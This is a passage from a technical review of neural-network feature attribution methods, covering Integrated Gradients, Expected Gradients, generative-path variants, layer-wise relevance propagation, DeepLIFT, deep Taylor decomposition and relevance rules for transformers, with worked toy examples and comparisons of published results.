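|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 6 | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| Straight path from (0, 0) | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| From (0, 0), moving x1 first | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| From (0, 0), moving x2 first | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
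| Straight path from (1, 1) | 3 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| From (1, 1), moving x1 first | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |

If x1 moves first from (0, 0), the output doesn't change because x2 is still 0, so x1 gets no credit. Moving x2 from 0 to 2 then raises the output by 6, and x2 gets all the credit. On the straight path, both features increase together and share the credit equally. The choice of path changes how the credit is divided but not the total. Starting from (1, 1) instead reduces the total from 6 to 5, because the output there is 1. Gradient times input fails completeness here. It attributes twice the actual change because it applies the steep slopes at (3, 2) to the whole distance from zero.

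The path makes no difference if the model is additive, meaning that its output is a constant plus a separate term for each feature:

f(x) = b + h1(x1) + … + hn(xn).

When a network is additive, meaning its output is a sum of functions hi(xi) of single features, the slope for xi depends only on xi. Feature i therefore gets hi(xi) − hi(ri) along any path, and the choice of path matters only when features interact. The two-microphone network, x1 − x2, is additive, so only the choice of reference mattered there.

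Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value with a single reference both give (3, 3) for the product, but they can disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x1, x2), the smaller of two numbers, at the input (1, 3) with a reference of (0, 0). Integrated Gradients gives x1 all the credit because x1 is always the smaller along the straight path from the reference to the input. The Shapley value gives each feature 0.5 because it averages over the two orders of changing the features, and the feature changed last gets all the credit in each order. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring one answer over the other seems somewhat subjective.

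Schut and colleagues showed that the Shapley value and Integrated Gradients are the two extremes of one family of methods. Their method moves the features from the reference to the input in randomly chosen groups, with a straight path for each group. Groups of one feature give the Shapley value, and one group containing every feature gives Integrated Gradients. They found that even large groups produced maps that closely resembled estimated Shapley values and took far less time to compute. This suggests that Shapley values for images can be approximated without moving pixels one at a time, but it doesn't settle which reference to use.

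### Expected Gradients

Expected Gradients, from Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, averages Integrated Gradients over many references, usually training examples:

ai = E[ (xi − ri) × ∂f/∂xi (r + t(x − r)) ].

The average runs over both the reference r and the position t along the line, so the method doesn't need a full integral for every reference. It repeatedly draws a training example as the reference and a random position between 0 and 1, computes the gradient there, and multiplies it by the difference between the input and the reference. Because of the sampling, completeness holds only approximately.

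Erion and colleagues compared Expected Gradients with Integrated Gradients on 18 tests, using synthetic data with correlated features. Expected Gradients did better on 17, but usually only slightly. In a typical test, it scored 3.73 and Integrated Gradients 3.67, while the plain gradient scored 0.10 and a random ranking 0.03. So on these data, most of the improvement over the plain gradient came from measuring contributions instead of slopes, and averaging over references added little.

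Expected Gradients uses realistic references, but the points between a reference and the input may not be realistic. For example, the midpoint between two photographs looks like a double exposure. The method therefore assumes that the network's gradients on such mixtures are meaningful, just as Integrated Gradients does for darkened images.

Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Weighted Average Gradients for Feature Attribution* that some references suit an input better than others, and that a plain average lets bad ones distort the result. For each reference, they compute attributions and count how many top-ranked features they must mask before the score drops to a set fraction of its original value. They give more weight to references that need fewer masked features, and report improvements of 10 to 35% over Expected Gradients. However, masking a feature means setting it to zero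 or some other neutral value, so the weights depend on another reference. And because the weights favor references that produce a fast drop in the score, part of any good result on a test that removes features comes from how the weights were chosen.

### Keeping the path near real data

Other researchers have changed the path so that it passes through more realistic inputs. Blur IG starts from a heavily blurred copy of the picture and gradually sharpens it, which changes the reference as well as the path. Guided IG starts from the black image but moves only the pixels with the smallest slopes at each step, to avoid regions where the slopes are large for reasons unrelated to the picture. The path then depends on the network, so two networks may get explanations based on different paths.

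More elaborate methods use generative models, networks trained to produce realistic images. Some compress the picture into a short code, follow a curved path through the space of codes, and turn each code along the way back into a picture. Others use diffusion or flow models, which turn random noise into an image step by step. Running such a model backwards from a photograph gives the noise it would have started from. These methods use that noise as the reference and the partly formed images as the path.

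A path that can move freely can credit a feature that is the same in the input and the reference. Suppose the reference for the product model is (3, 0), so x1 doesn't need to change. The straight path gives (0, 6), but a path that lowers x1 to 1, raises x2 to 2 and then returns x1 to 3 gives (4, 2). This might be useful if the detour followed realistic inputs, because black pixels could then receive credit against a black reference. The credit also depends on which detour the generative model produces.

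Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, found problems in two published methods of this kind, DDPath and DiffIG. DDPath averages the slopes along the path without multiplying them by the movement. For f(x) = x, it gives an attribution of 1 however far x has moved, so it doesn't satisfy completeness. DiffIG steers its path with a model trained to predict nearly the same score that its developers used to evaluate the method. Their own results show that the method still reached 96 to 99% of the best score with the steering turned off, which suggests that most of the benefit came from averaging over many paths.

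### Testing whether curved paths help

Methods that use generative models usually change the reference and the path together, so a better score doesn't reveal which change helped. Kavak and Wachinger separate them by writing any path as a straight line plus a deviation:

γ(t) = (1 − t)r + t·x + d(t), where d(0) = d(1) = 0.

The reference r determines the total credit, f(x) − f(r). The deviation d can only shift credit between features. If d is zero, the method is ordinary Integrated Gradients.

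They then considered optimal transport, which other researchers had used to justify curved paths. Optimal transport turns one distribution, such as random noise, into another, such as photographs, while minimizing some measure of the movement required. The quadratic version minimizes the average squared distance. If both distributions are spread smoothly and have finite variance, the best plan pairs each photograph with one noise image. A known theorem shows that each noise image travels to its photograph in a straight line at constant speed, because any detour would add distance. The deviation is therefore zero, and the attributions are those of Integrated Gradients with the paired noise image as the reference.

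An exact solution would therefore change the reference without improving the path. Trained generators only approximate the solution, and their paths bend. But the transport cost doesn't involve the classifier, so there is no particular reason to expect a path with a low transport cost to explain the classifier well.

Kavak and Wachinger tested whether the bends help in practice, using three image collections, two classifiers and two generators (a flow model and a diffusion model). They scored the attributions with nine metrics. Three of the metrics require the object's location, which one collection lacks, so each comparison involved 48 statistical tests per generator.

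| Comparison | Generator | First better | No clear difference | Second better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straightened path vs. curved path | Flow | 10 | 25 | 13 |
| Straightened path vs. curved path | Diffusion | 33 | 12 | 3 |
| Shuffled references vs. own references | Flow | 16 | 28 | 4 |
| Shuffled references vs. own references | Diffusion | 17 | 28 | 3 |
| Fresh noise vs. full generative method | Flow | 23 | 20 | 5 |
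| Fresh noise vs. full generative method | Diffusion | 40 | 8 | 0 |

The first comparison kept both endpoints and straightened the path between them, which clearly helped with the diffusion model. The results were more even with the flow model, and the curved path did better on one metric in all six combinations of images and classifier. These results fit Kavak and Wachinger's conclusion that curved paths give no consistent benefit, but they don't rule out a small benefit with some generators.

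The second comparison kept the paths straight but gave each photograph the noise image that belonged to another. This swap made no clear difference in 56 of the 96 tests and improved the results in 33, although it should have worsened them if a tailored reference were valuable. The last comparison dropped the generator and used a straight path from a single image of fresh random noise. It did better than the full method far more often than it did worse.

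Averaging over several noise images helped further. Their preferred method, Expected Gaussian IG, draws 16 images of Gaussian noise, cuts off values outside the valid pixel range, and averages the 16 sets of attributions. It beat an average over 16 random paths from one noise image in 40 of 48 tests, and lost in one. It ranked first of 15 methods on seven of the nine metrics and second on the other two. These are the average scores on four of the metrics:

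| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Top pixel on the object (higher is better) | Similarity between classes (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.199 | 0.293 | 0.690 | 0.620 |
| Integrated Gradients, black reference | 0.264 | 0.277 | 0.709 | 0.612 |
| Expected Gradients | 0.174 | 0.372 | 0.774 | 0.478 |
| Guided IG | 0.227 | 0.261 | 0.820 | 0.612 |
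| Blur IG | 0.203 | 0.302 | 0.840 | 0.530 |
| Curved path, flow model | 0.136 | 0.335 | 0.792 | 0.585 |
| One noise reference | 0.127 | 0.347 | 0.806 | 0.527 |
| 16 noise references | 0.090 | 0.458 | 0.851 | 0.400 |

The ranking leaves out three of the 15 methods, which worked on only one of the classifiers. One of these, Guided Grad-CAM, located the object better on that classifier, but its maps changed little when Kavak and Wachinger asked about a different class. The winning method used 16 times as many gradients as most of the other methods. With a single noise reference, it scored better than Expected Gradients on deletion but worse on insertion.

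Five of the nine metrics (deletion, insertion and three correlation measures) use a reference of their own, replacing pixels with the average colour of the training images and measuring how the output changes. That colour is close to mid-grey, and the noise is centred on mid-grey too, so these metrics may score a noise reference higher than a black one. This may also explain why gradient times input did better than Integrated Gradients on deletion and insertion. Pixel values in the study ran from −1 to 1, so the implicit zero reference of gradient times input is a mid-grey image. A plain grey reference would have been a useful control, but it wasn't among the 15 methods.

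The other four metrics use no reference. Three measure whether high-scoring pixels fall on the object, and one measures how similar the maps for two different classes are. The noise average came first on three of the four and second on the other, so matching colours doesn't fully explain its lead. However, a map can cover the object even if the classifier relies on the background.

Noise references did better than real training images, even though noise looks nothing like a photograph. This is evidence against the idea that a path must stay near real data to give good attributions, at least for image classifiers and by these measures. Kavak and Wachinger didn't test the methods that follow paths through a space of codes.

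### What the gradient of a logit describes

With classifiers, people usually apply these methods to a logit. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that a logit's gradient can change completely without any change in the network's predictions. The probability of class i is

pi = exp(fi) / Σ exp(fj).

Adding the same function of the input to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by the same factor, so the probabilities stay the same.

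Suppose a classifier has a logit of x1 for "cat" and −x1 for "dog". The gradient of the "cat" logit is (1, 0). Adding 5·x2 to both logits changes this gradient to (1, 5), so x2 now looks five times as important as x1, although x2 has no effect on the decision. Integrated Gradients has the same problem. At the input (1, 1) with a reference of (0, 0), its attributions also change from (1, 0) to (1, 5).

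One solution is to explain the difference between two logits, in which the added function cancels out. Shrikumar and colleagues similarly subtract the average over all classes from the weights leading into each logit, which removes anything that raises every class equally.

The argument shows that gradients could be arbitrary, but in practice they often outline the object. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that this is because the logits also behave like a model of what the images in each class look like. If exp(fi) is proportional to the density of class i, meaning how common each possible image is within the class, then the gradient of fi shows which changes would make the image more typical of that class. This doesn't necessarily explain why the network chose that class over the others, because a whisker might make an image more typical of a cat without helping to tell cats from other whiskered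 animals.

They tested this idea by training versions of an image classifier on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. One version had an extra training term that pushed its implicit density towards the real one, and another had a term that pushed it away. A third had a penalty on large gradients, which also improved the implicit density. They then replaced the pixels that each version's gradients ranked as least important and measured the loss of accuracy. Gradients from the versions with better densities were better at finding pixels that didn't matter, and gradients from the version with a worse density were the worst at it.

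In a second experiment, Srinivas and Fleuret used the gradients from all the versions to explain the ordinary classifier. The gradients of the two versions with better densities identified the pixels that were unimportant to that classifier more accurately than its own gradients did. This is easier to explain if good gradient maps mostly reflect what the images look like than if gradients mainly describe how a particular network decides. But the experiments don't show that a realistic density is the reason ordinary networks have structured gradients, and Srinivas and Fleuret leave open why training would produce one. They advise against using logit gradients for interpretation, but suggest that people who must use them train the network in one of the two ways that improved its density.

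In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas and Bordt (2023) offer a later explanation of why networks trained to resist small disturbances tend to have gradients that make sense to people, one that doesn't require the network to contain a good model of the images. They show that if a network responds less to changes that make an image unrealistic than to changes that keep it realistic, its gradients will look roughly like realistic changes. They confirmed this pattern in networks trained for robustness in three different ways. A clean gradient map may therefore be a sign of robust training, and its clarity alone doesn't show that it identifies the reasons for a particular decision.

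## Attribution by passing the output back through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, divides the output score among the units of the last hidden layer. It then divides each unit's share, called its relevance, among the units that feed it, and continues back through the layers until it has distributed the whole score among the inputs. This requires one forward pass and one backward pass, so it takes about as much compute as calculating a gradient. Users don't choose a reference directly, but the rule they choose for dividing the relevance implies one.

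### The rules on a small network

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden units and no biases:

h1 = ReLU(2·x1 − x2), h2 = ReLU(−x1 + 2·x2), f = h1 + 2·h2.

At the input (3, 2), the first hidden unit receives 6 from x1 and −2 from x2, so h1 = 4. The second receives −3 and 4, so h2 = 1. The output is 4 + 2 = 6.

On the way back, the output has a relevance of 6. Since h1 contributed 4 of it and h2 contributed 2, those are their relevances. The conservation rule requires the relevances in every layer to have the same total, so the inputs' relevances must also add up to 6.

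The 0 rule divides each unit's relevance in proportion to what its inputs contributed. If ai is the value of unit i, wij its weight into unit j, and zij = ai·wij its contribution, then

Ri = Σj [ zij / Σk zkj ] × Rj.

The contributions to h1 are 6 and −2, which add up to 4, so h1 passes 6 to x1 and −2 to x2. The contributions to h2 are −3 and 4, which add up to 1. The relevance of h2 is 2, twice that sum, so h2 passes −6 to x1 and 8 to x2. In total, x1 gets 0 and x2 gets 6.

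The second unit shows a weakness of this rule. When contributions nearly cancel, the formula divides by a small number, and a modest relevance turns into large scores of opposite sign. The epsilon rule keeps the denominator away from zero by adding a small constant ε with the same sign as the denominator. The constant absorbs some of the relevance, so conservation becomes approximate.

The gamma rule conserves relevance but favours positive contributions. It replaces each weight w with w + γ·max(w, 0), so γ = 1 doubles the positive weights. The alpha-beta rule treats positive and negative contributions separately. It divides α times the unit's relevance among the positive contributions and subtracts β times that relevance across the negative ones. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) gives α − β = 1 as the condition for conservation.

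The table applies each rule to the step from the hidden units to the inputs. It uses an unusually large ε to make the effect visible.

| Rule | x1 | x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 rule | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Epsilon rule, ε = 1 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 4.2 |
| Gamma rule, γ = 1 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 6 |
| Alpha-beta rule, α = 2, β = 1 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Alpha-beta rule, α = 1, β = 0 | 4 | 2 | 6 |

The 0 rule gives all the credit to x2, and the alpha-beta rule with α = 2 gives all of it to x1. Both conserve relevance here, but the alpha-beta rule does so only where a unit has contributions of both signs. At the output, where both contributions are positive, α = 2 would have turned 6 into 12. Conservation is a weak requirement, as Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) acknowledge in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*. Spreading the score evenly over an image satisfies it, as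 does giving the whole score to the first pixel.

### The hidden reference of zero

In ReLU networks, the 0 rule gives exactly the same scores as gradient times input. Suppose the relevance of each unit in some layer equals its value times the slope of the output with respect to it. This is true at the output, where the slope is 1. The rule divides each unit's relevance by the sum of its contributions, which equals the unit's value if the unit is active, so only the slope remains. The unit therefore passes ai × wij × (its slope) to input i. Adding this up over all the units that i feeds gives ai times the slope for i, so the same relation holds in the layer below, and in every layer down to the input.

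In the example, the slopes are 2·1 − 1·2 = 0 for x1 and −1·1 + 2·2 = 3 for x2. Multiplying them by 3 and 2 gives (0, 6) again.

Without biases, the hidden reference is zero. Doubling the input doubles the value of every unit, so the same units are active all along the line from (0, 0) to (3, 2), and the slopes don't change. The 0 rule therefore gives the same attributions as Integrated Gradients with a reference of zero.

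*Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) includes the bias in the denominator, so the bias receives a share of the relevance. The 0 rule then still equals gradient times input, but the inputs no longer account for the whole output. In the earlier saturation example, 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, the bias receives all the relevance and x receives none. If the rule leaves the bias out of the denominator, its share goes to the inputs. For example, ReLU(x + 1) equals 2 at x = 1, and x receives 1 if the denominator includes the bias and 2 if it doesn't.

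The 0 rule also inherits the gradient's instability. Gibaru and Nyiri (2026), in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, added noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 to the inputs of an image classifier. The 0 rule's map changed by 1.5%, against about 0.1% or less for the other rules they tested. The main practical reason for using the gamma and alpha-beta rules is that they make the maps steadier, but they also make the reference harder to name.

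### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar and colleagues proposed in *Not Just A Black Box*, makes the reference explicit. It runs the network on both the input and a chosen reference, records the value of every unit in both runs, and passes back the differences between them.

For a weighted sum, each input's contribution to the difference is its weight times its change. For a ReLU, DeepLIFT divides the change in the unit's output by the change in its sum, and uses this ratio in place of the slope. To get an input's attribution, DeepLIFT multiplies the weights and ratios along each route from that input to the output, adds up the products, and multiplies the total by the change in the input. The attributions satisfy completeness.

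This solves the saturation problem. Between x = 0 and x = 2, the sum inside ReLU(1 − x) falls from 1 to −1, a change of −2, while the unit's output falls from 1 to 0, a change of −1. The ratio of the second change to the first is 0.5, although the slope at x = 2 is 0. The weights on either side of the ReLU are both −1, so the attribution to x is (−1) × 0.5 × (−1) × 2 = 1, the full change in the network's output.

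In the small network, a reference of (0, 0) gives the same attributions as the 0 rule, (0, 6). A reference of (0, 2) differs from the input only in x1. Between this reference and the input, the sum in h1 rises from −2 to 4 and its output rises from 0 to 4, so the ratio is 2/3 and x1 contributes 4 through h1. It contributes −6 through h2, so its total attribution is −2, which equals the change in the network's output from 8 to 6. This is the effect of changing x1 from 0 to its actual value while x2 stays at 2, and none of the LRP rules in the table gives it.

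Like Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT depends on the quality of its reference, but it runs the network only on the input and the reference, not on anything in between, such as a half-darkened photograph. But it applies its ratios one unit at a time, which assumes that each unit's change can be divided fairly among its inputs without considering the network as a whole.

### Deep Taylor decomposition

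LRP began as a set of rules that seemed sensible and worked well. Montavon and colleagues wanted to derive the rules from a principle, and they started from the Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point by a straight line. For a root point r, where f(r) = 0,

f(x) ≈ Σ (slope for feature i at r) × (xi − ri).

Each term is the relevance of one feature. A root point is a reference input for which the network's output is zero, and they recommend choosing one as close to the actual input as possible. In their example of a network that detects buildings, a good root point would be the same photograph with the building blurred away and the trees and sky unchanged, so that only the building's pixels differ and get credit.

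Finding such a point for a whole network is slow and may fail, so deep Taylor decomposition makes a separate approximation for each unit, with a root point in the space of the layer below. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review of the field, notes that different units can have different root points.

The unit h1 = ReLU(2·x1 − x2) shows how choosing a root point determines a rule. Its value at (3, 2) is 4, and its roots are the points where x2 is twice x1.

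| Root point for h1 | Relevance of x1 | Relevance of x2 | Corresponding rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 6 | −2 | 0 rule |
| (1, 2), reached by lowering only x1 | 4 | 0 | Alpha-beta with α = 1, β = 0 |
| (1.4, 2.8), the nearest root | 3.2 | 0.8 | "w² rule" (shares proportional to squared weights) |

The second row is the z+ rule, which Montavon and colleagues recommended for layers with positive inputs. It lowers only the inputs that contribute positively. For h2, it lowers x2 and leaves x1 unchanged, so the root point is (3, 1.5). The final scores of (4, 2) therefore combine comparisons with (1, 2) and (3, 1.5). It is hard to say what the scores mean because they aren't based on a single reference input.

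*Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) extends the derivation to networks with many layers. It treats each unit's relevance as the unit's value times a positive constant, so that each layer can be handled like the simple case. This step removes the need to compute root points, but much of the later criticism applies to it.

### Problems with the root points

*A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Sixt and Landgraf, 2022) examined whether the theory supports the rules. The question mattered because papers had cited the theory as a reason to trust LRP.

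A ReLU network divides the input space into linear regions, and the slopes are constant within each region. A straight-line approximation made in one region can be badly wrong in another, so a root point must lie in the same region as the input. Sixt and Landgraf's first result is a proof that working layer by layer doesn't relax this requirement. In deep networks these regions tend to be tiny, which leaves little room for a root point that removes the building.

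Next, they considered root points that stay fixed when the input moves slightly. They proved that the relevances then take the form

R(x) = R(r) + (gradient at x) × (x − r), feature by feature.

With a root of zero and no relevance at the root, the method is gradient times input. Montavon and colleagues developed the method partly to be more stable than the gradient, but it isn't more stable with such roots. They would otherwise be a natural choice, since one could pick a single good root for each region.

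The remaining option is to let the root point change with the input, as in the z+ rule. How it changes then affects the relevance that reaches the next layer down. The theory places almost no limit on this change, so Sixt and Landgraf conclude that a suitable choice of root points can justify any explanation.

Even the single unit h1 shows this freedom. Its root points have the form (a, 2a) and give relevances of 6 − 2a and 2a − 2. With a = 3 the relevances are (0, 4), and with a = 53 they are (−100, 104). Any pair of numbers that adds up to 4 is possible. Preferring nearby roots would rule out the absurd cases, but the nearest root leads to the w² rule, not to the rules people mostly use.

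Sixt and Landgraf built a three-layer network with ten inputs and random weights, and computed the root points that various rules imply for 1,000 random inputs. They then compared the gradient at each root point with the gradient at the original input, since two points in the same region must have the same gradient. Every rule failed this test for some inputs, and under one rule only 38.7% of the root points passed. For 13.85%, the output at the root point was the same as at the original input, which left no difference to attribute to the features. A small, untrained network can't show how often these problems occur in networks used in practice, but the failures show that the rules don't guarantee a root point in the same region as the input, as the theory requires.

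### Maps that ignore the question

The criticism arose from a practical problem that Sixt, Granz and Landgraf found in 2020. Maps from the z+ rule hardly change when one asks about a different class, or even when one randomises the last layer. Under this rule, each unit divides its relevance into positive shares, and repeating this over many layers removes most of the effect of where the relevance started. Suppose one unit passes 70% of its relevance to the left and 30% to the right, while another passes 40% and 60%. If every layer divides relevance this way, the choice of starting unit changes the left-hand share by 30 percentage points after one layer, but by only 0.24 points after five.

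*Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) had already reported a similar result for the image classifiers it studied. The same units received nonzero relevance whichever class the researchers explained.

In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020), some of LRP's developers replied to the 2020 finding. They tested attribution methods on questions about artificial scenes, where the objects relevant to each question are known. The z+ rule picked out the right objects very well, and they suggested that the problem might become serious only in networks with very many layers.

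Sixt and Landgraf repeated the set-up with a network that answered 93.47% of the questions correctly. They compared 1,000 maps for the right answer with maps for a wrong answer and maps for a different question. Changing the question moved the highlighted area, but changing the answer made no visible difference. They trace this to the network's design, which attaches the question to every pair of image locations after the first layers process the image. The next layers respond more strongly to locations that match the question, so the map can highlight the right object without any information from the final layers, which choose the answer. Both sides' observations were therefore correct, because a map can score well on locating objects without showing why the network answered "cube" and not "sphere".

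Practitioners now usually mix rules. A common combination uses the z+ rule in the convolutional layers, which scan an image for local patterns, and the 0 rule in the final layers, so that the map responds to the chosen class. Sarpong and Commey report that such combinations follow a network's behaviour more closely than any single rule. Sixt and Landgraf object that the map is still insensitive to the later convolutional layers, and that the theory offers no principled way to choose the mixture. People choose it by testing. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) tried combinations of rules on each network it studied and kept the one that did best on a faithfulness test. This is reasonable, but any weakness in the test affects which combination is chosen.

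LRP's developers have also challenged the tests that randomise a network's weights, in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022). Other recent work has looked for a better foundation than root points. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026), partly from the Berlin institutes where much of LRP originated, describes the backward pass as a game between two players, one for positive and one for negative contributions. The whole alpha-beta family of rules can be derived from how the two players play, whereas deep Taylor decomposition justified only the case with α = 1 and β = 0. The paper doesn't reply directly to Sixt and Landgraf.

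Gibaru and Nyiri instead treat relevance as a flow that loses nothing on its way through the network, and choose the flow that stays closest to a given template. Several LRP rules, including the 0 rule, correspond to different templates. Both proposals define the rules precisely without any root points, but someone still has to choose α and β, or the template.

### Transformers

Language models and many image models are now transformers. A transformer breaks its input into tokens, such as pieces of words or patches of an image, and represents each by a list of numbers. Its attention layers let the tokens exchange information. For each token, the network computes a query, a key and a value. It compares one token's query with all the keys to get raw scores, and the softmax function turns these into weights that add up to 1. The token then receives the weighted average of all the values.

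The rules so far assume that each unit adds up inputs multiplied by fixed weights. Attention weights depend on the input, so the network multiplies two computed quantities, and credit could reasonably go to both.

Two main methods handle this. CP-LRP (Ali et al., 2022) treats the attention weights as constants and sends all the relevance through the values. It explains what the tokens contributed given those weights, but gives them no credit for influencing the weights. AttnLRP (Achtibat et al., 2024) splits the relevance of each product equally between the weight and the value. It then passes the weights' half back through the softmax, using a linear approximation, to the queries and keys.

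### Same function, different scores

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows a problem with the equal split, which is that the attributions can depend on the order of multiplication. For example, the product x1·x2·x3 at (2, 3, 4) is 24. If a network multiplies x1 by x2 first and then multiplies the result by x3, the backward pass gives 12 to x3 and 6 each to x1 and x2. If the network multiplies x2 by x3 first, x1 gets 12, and x2 and x3 get 6 each.

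| Method | x1 | x2 | x3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split, (x1·x2)·x3 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| Equal split, x1·(x2·x3) | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| Integrated Gradients or Shapley value, reference of zero | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| Leave-one-out score, with zero for the removed feature | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |

The leave-one-out score is the change in the output when you remove one feature and keep the rest. Setting any factor to zero makes the product zero, so each factor scores 24. The score uses only the network's outputs, so it doesn't depend on how the network groups the multiplication.

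A method has implementation invariance if it gives the same attributions for any two networks that compute the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues showed in 2017 that LRP and DeepLIFT lack this property. A pair of networks much like theirs is ReLU(x1 − 1 − x2) and ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − x2), whose outputs are equal when the inputs aren't negative. At (3, 1), with a reference of zero, DeepLIFT gives (1.5, −0.5) for the first and (2, −1) for the second. Integrated Gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both.

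Whether this is a defect depends on the purpose. Someone studying how a particular network computes its answer might want an explanation that reflects its internal steps. But programmers often choose how to group a multiplication based on speed, and it would be hard to defend a change in a loan applicant's attribution scores after a software update that left every decision the same.

You et al. checked that the effect occurs outside toy formulas. They built two versions of a small attention network that group its multiplications differently, which is possible because the network has no softmax. Both versions had the same weights and recognised handwritten digits with 85% accuracy. AttnLRP's scores for the two versions had a correlation of 0.79, where an invariant method would reach 1. Their correlation with leave-one-out scores was about 0.07 for one version and −0.07 for the other. Integrated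 Gradients was invariant but had a correlation of −0.37 with leave-one-out, so invariance alone doesn't make two methods agree.

### Tests on BERT

For a realistic case, You et al. used BERT, a 12-layer transformer, to classify sentences from film reviews (the SST data set) and whole film reviews (IMDB) as positive or negative. They measured how well each method's scores correlated with the leave-one-out scores. They also removed tokens in order of score, once starting with the most important and once with the least important, and measured the gap between the two results. A larger gap means that the scores better separate important tokens from unimportant ones. The comparison included attention rollout, which multiplies the attention weights of successive layers and ignores the rest of the network.

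| Method | SST: correlation | SST: gap | IMDB: correlation | IMDB: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

On single sentences, CP-LRP agreed with leave-one-out much better than AttnLRP did. You et al. attribute this to the softmax step. When the raw scores are all large and similar, small changes to them hardly affect the attention weights, so a linear approximation assigns little credit, even if removing a token would have a large effect. To locate the problem, they switched off AttnLRP's softmax rule in single layers and in growing groups of layers. The largest improvements came from the middle and later layers.

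On whole reviews, the two variants were almost equal, and neither agreed very well with leave-one-out. This may be due as much to leave-one-out as to LRP, because a long review usually expresses its opinion several times, so removing any one word changes little. On IMDB, the gaps for both LRP variants were about twice the gap for the leave-one-out scores, which suggests that leave-one-out isn't a good standard for judging the other methods there. Removing tokens can also produce text unlike anything in the training data, as You and colleagues acknowledge.

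### Rules for newer networks

Each new kind of layer needs its own rule, and a missing rule can cause errors that nobody notices. Normalisation layers, for example, rescale a token's numbers to a standard spread, so doubling all the numbers doesn't change the layer's output. The slope in the direction of that doubling is therefore zero. Gradient times input sums to this slope, so without a special rule, the relevance that passes through the layer sums to zero. The usual remedy is to treat the scaling factor as a constant.

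In *HiLRP*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) found this failure in vision transformers that reduce an image's resolution in stages. When they applied AttnLRP to five such networks without adding rules for the new layers, the relevance at the input summed to zero in four of them and to 3.08 times the output score in the fifth. The maps still looked fine, and in one of the four networks with a sum of zero, the highest-scoring pixel lay on the object in 93% of the images.

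Their method sorts every step of a network into four types: weighted sums with fixed weights, products of two computed quantities, normalisations, and rearrangements. Each type has one rule, so a new network built from these steps needs no new derivation. For attention they chose CP-LRP, which kept 82% of the relevance in their tests, compared with 29% for AttnLRP. The sums no longer collapse, but across the five networks the relevance at the pixels still adds up to only between 13% and 77% of the output score. The loss comes mainly from the gamma rule in the first layers. Because of this loss, someone who needs the parts of a score to add up can't rely on these maps.

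For EfficientViT-B2, one of the five networks, the paper also compares the scores of image regions with estimated Shapley values. The rank correlation was 0.42 for HiLRP and 0.28 for Integrated Gradients. Estimating Shapley values also requires choosing something to replace the missing regions, so the correlation measures agreement between two methods and doesn't prove that either is correct.

A transformer has no information about the order of its tokens unless the network supplies it, for instance by adding a list of numbers for "third place" to the list for the word. *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) points out that earlier versions of LRP also discarded the relevance of these position numbers. Its method treats each input as a token together with its position and gives relevance to both. The rules also cover the more common design, in which the network rotates queries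 and keys by an angle that depends on position.

The method was tested on language models that classify film reviews by adding tokens back in order of relevance and measuring the error in the output. For LLaMA-2 7B, the error was 7.63 with AttnLRP and 6.52 with this method. For the smaller Tiny-LLaMA, it fell from 8.07 to 4.92, and using the position scores alone lowered it further, to 3.92. Position therefore carries information that AttnLRP leaves out. However, the method keeps only the positive scores when it combines words and positions, so its final scores don't have to add up to the output.

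LRP can also use an explicit reference. In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) compare a prompt with a second prompt in which two names have swapped roles. They multiply LRP's backward factors by the difference between the values from the two runs, instead of by the values from a single run as in ordinary LRP. They did this to predict the effect of copying an internal component's value from one run into the other. For one type of component in the language model GPT-2 Large, the predictions had a correlation of 0.956 with the true effects, compared with 0.006 for predictions from ordinary gradients. These scores are for parts of the network, not input features, but they show that LRP's rules can work well with a deliberately chosen reference.

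The most general approach so far applies rules to basic operations instead of layers. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) defines rules for 47 operations, such as adding or multiplying arrays of numbers, and its software applies them to whatever sequence of operations a network performs. The rules covered 31,440 of the 31,465 operations in 15 networks for images, text and sound. On an image classifier, the resulting maps scored 1.77 on a test that removes pixels in order of relevance, compared with 1.69 for an established LRP package.

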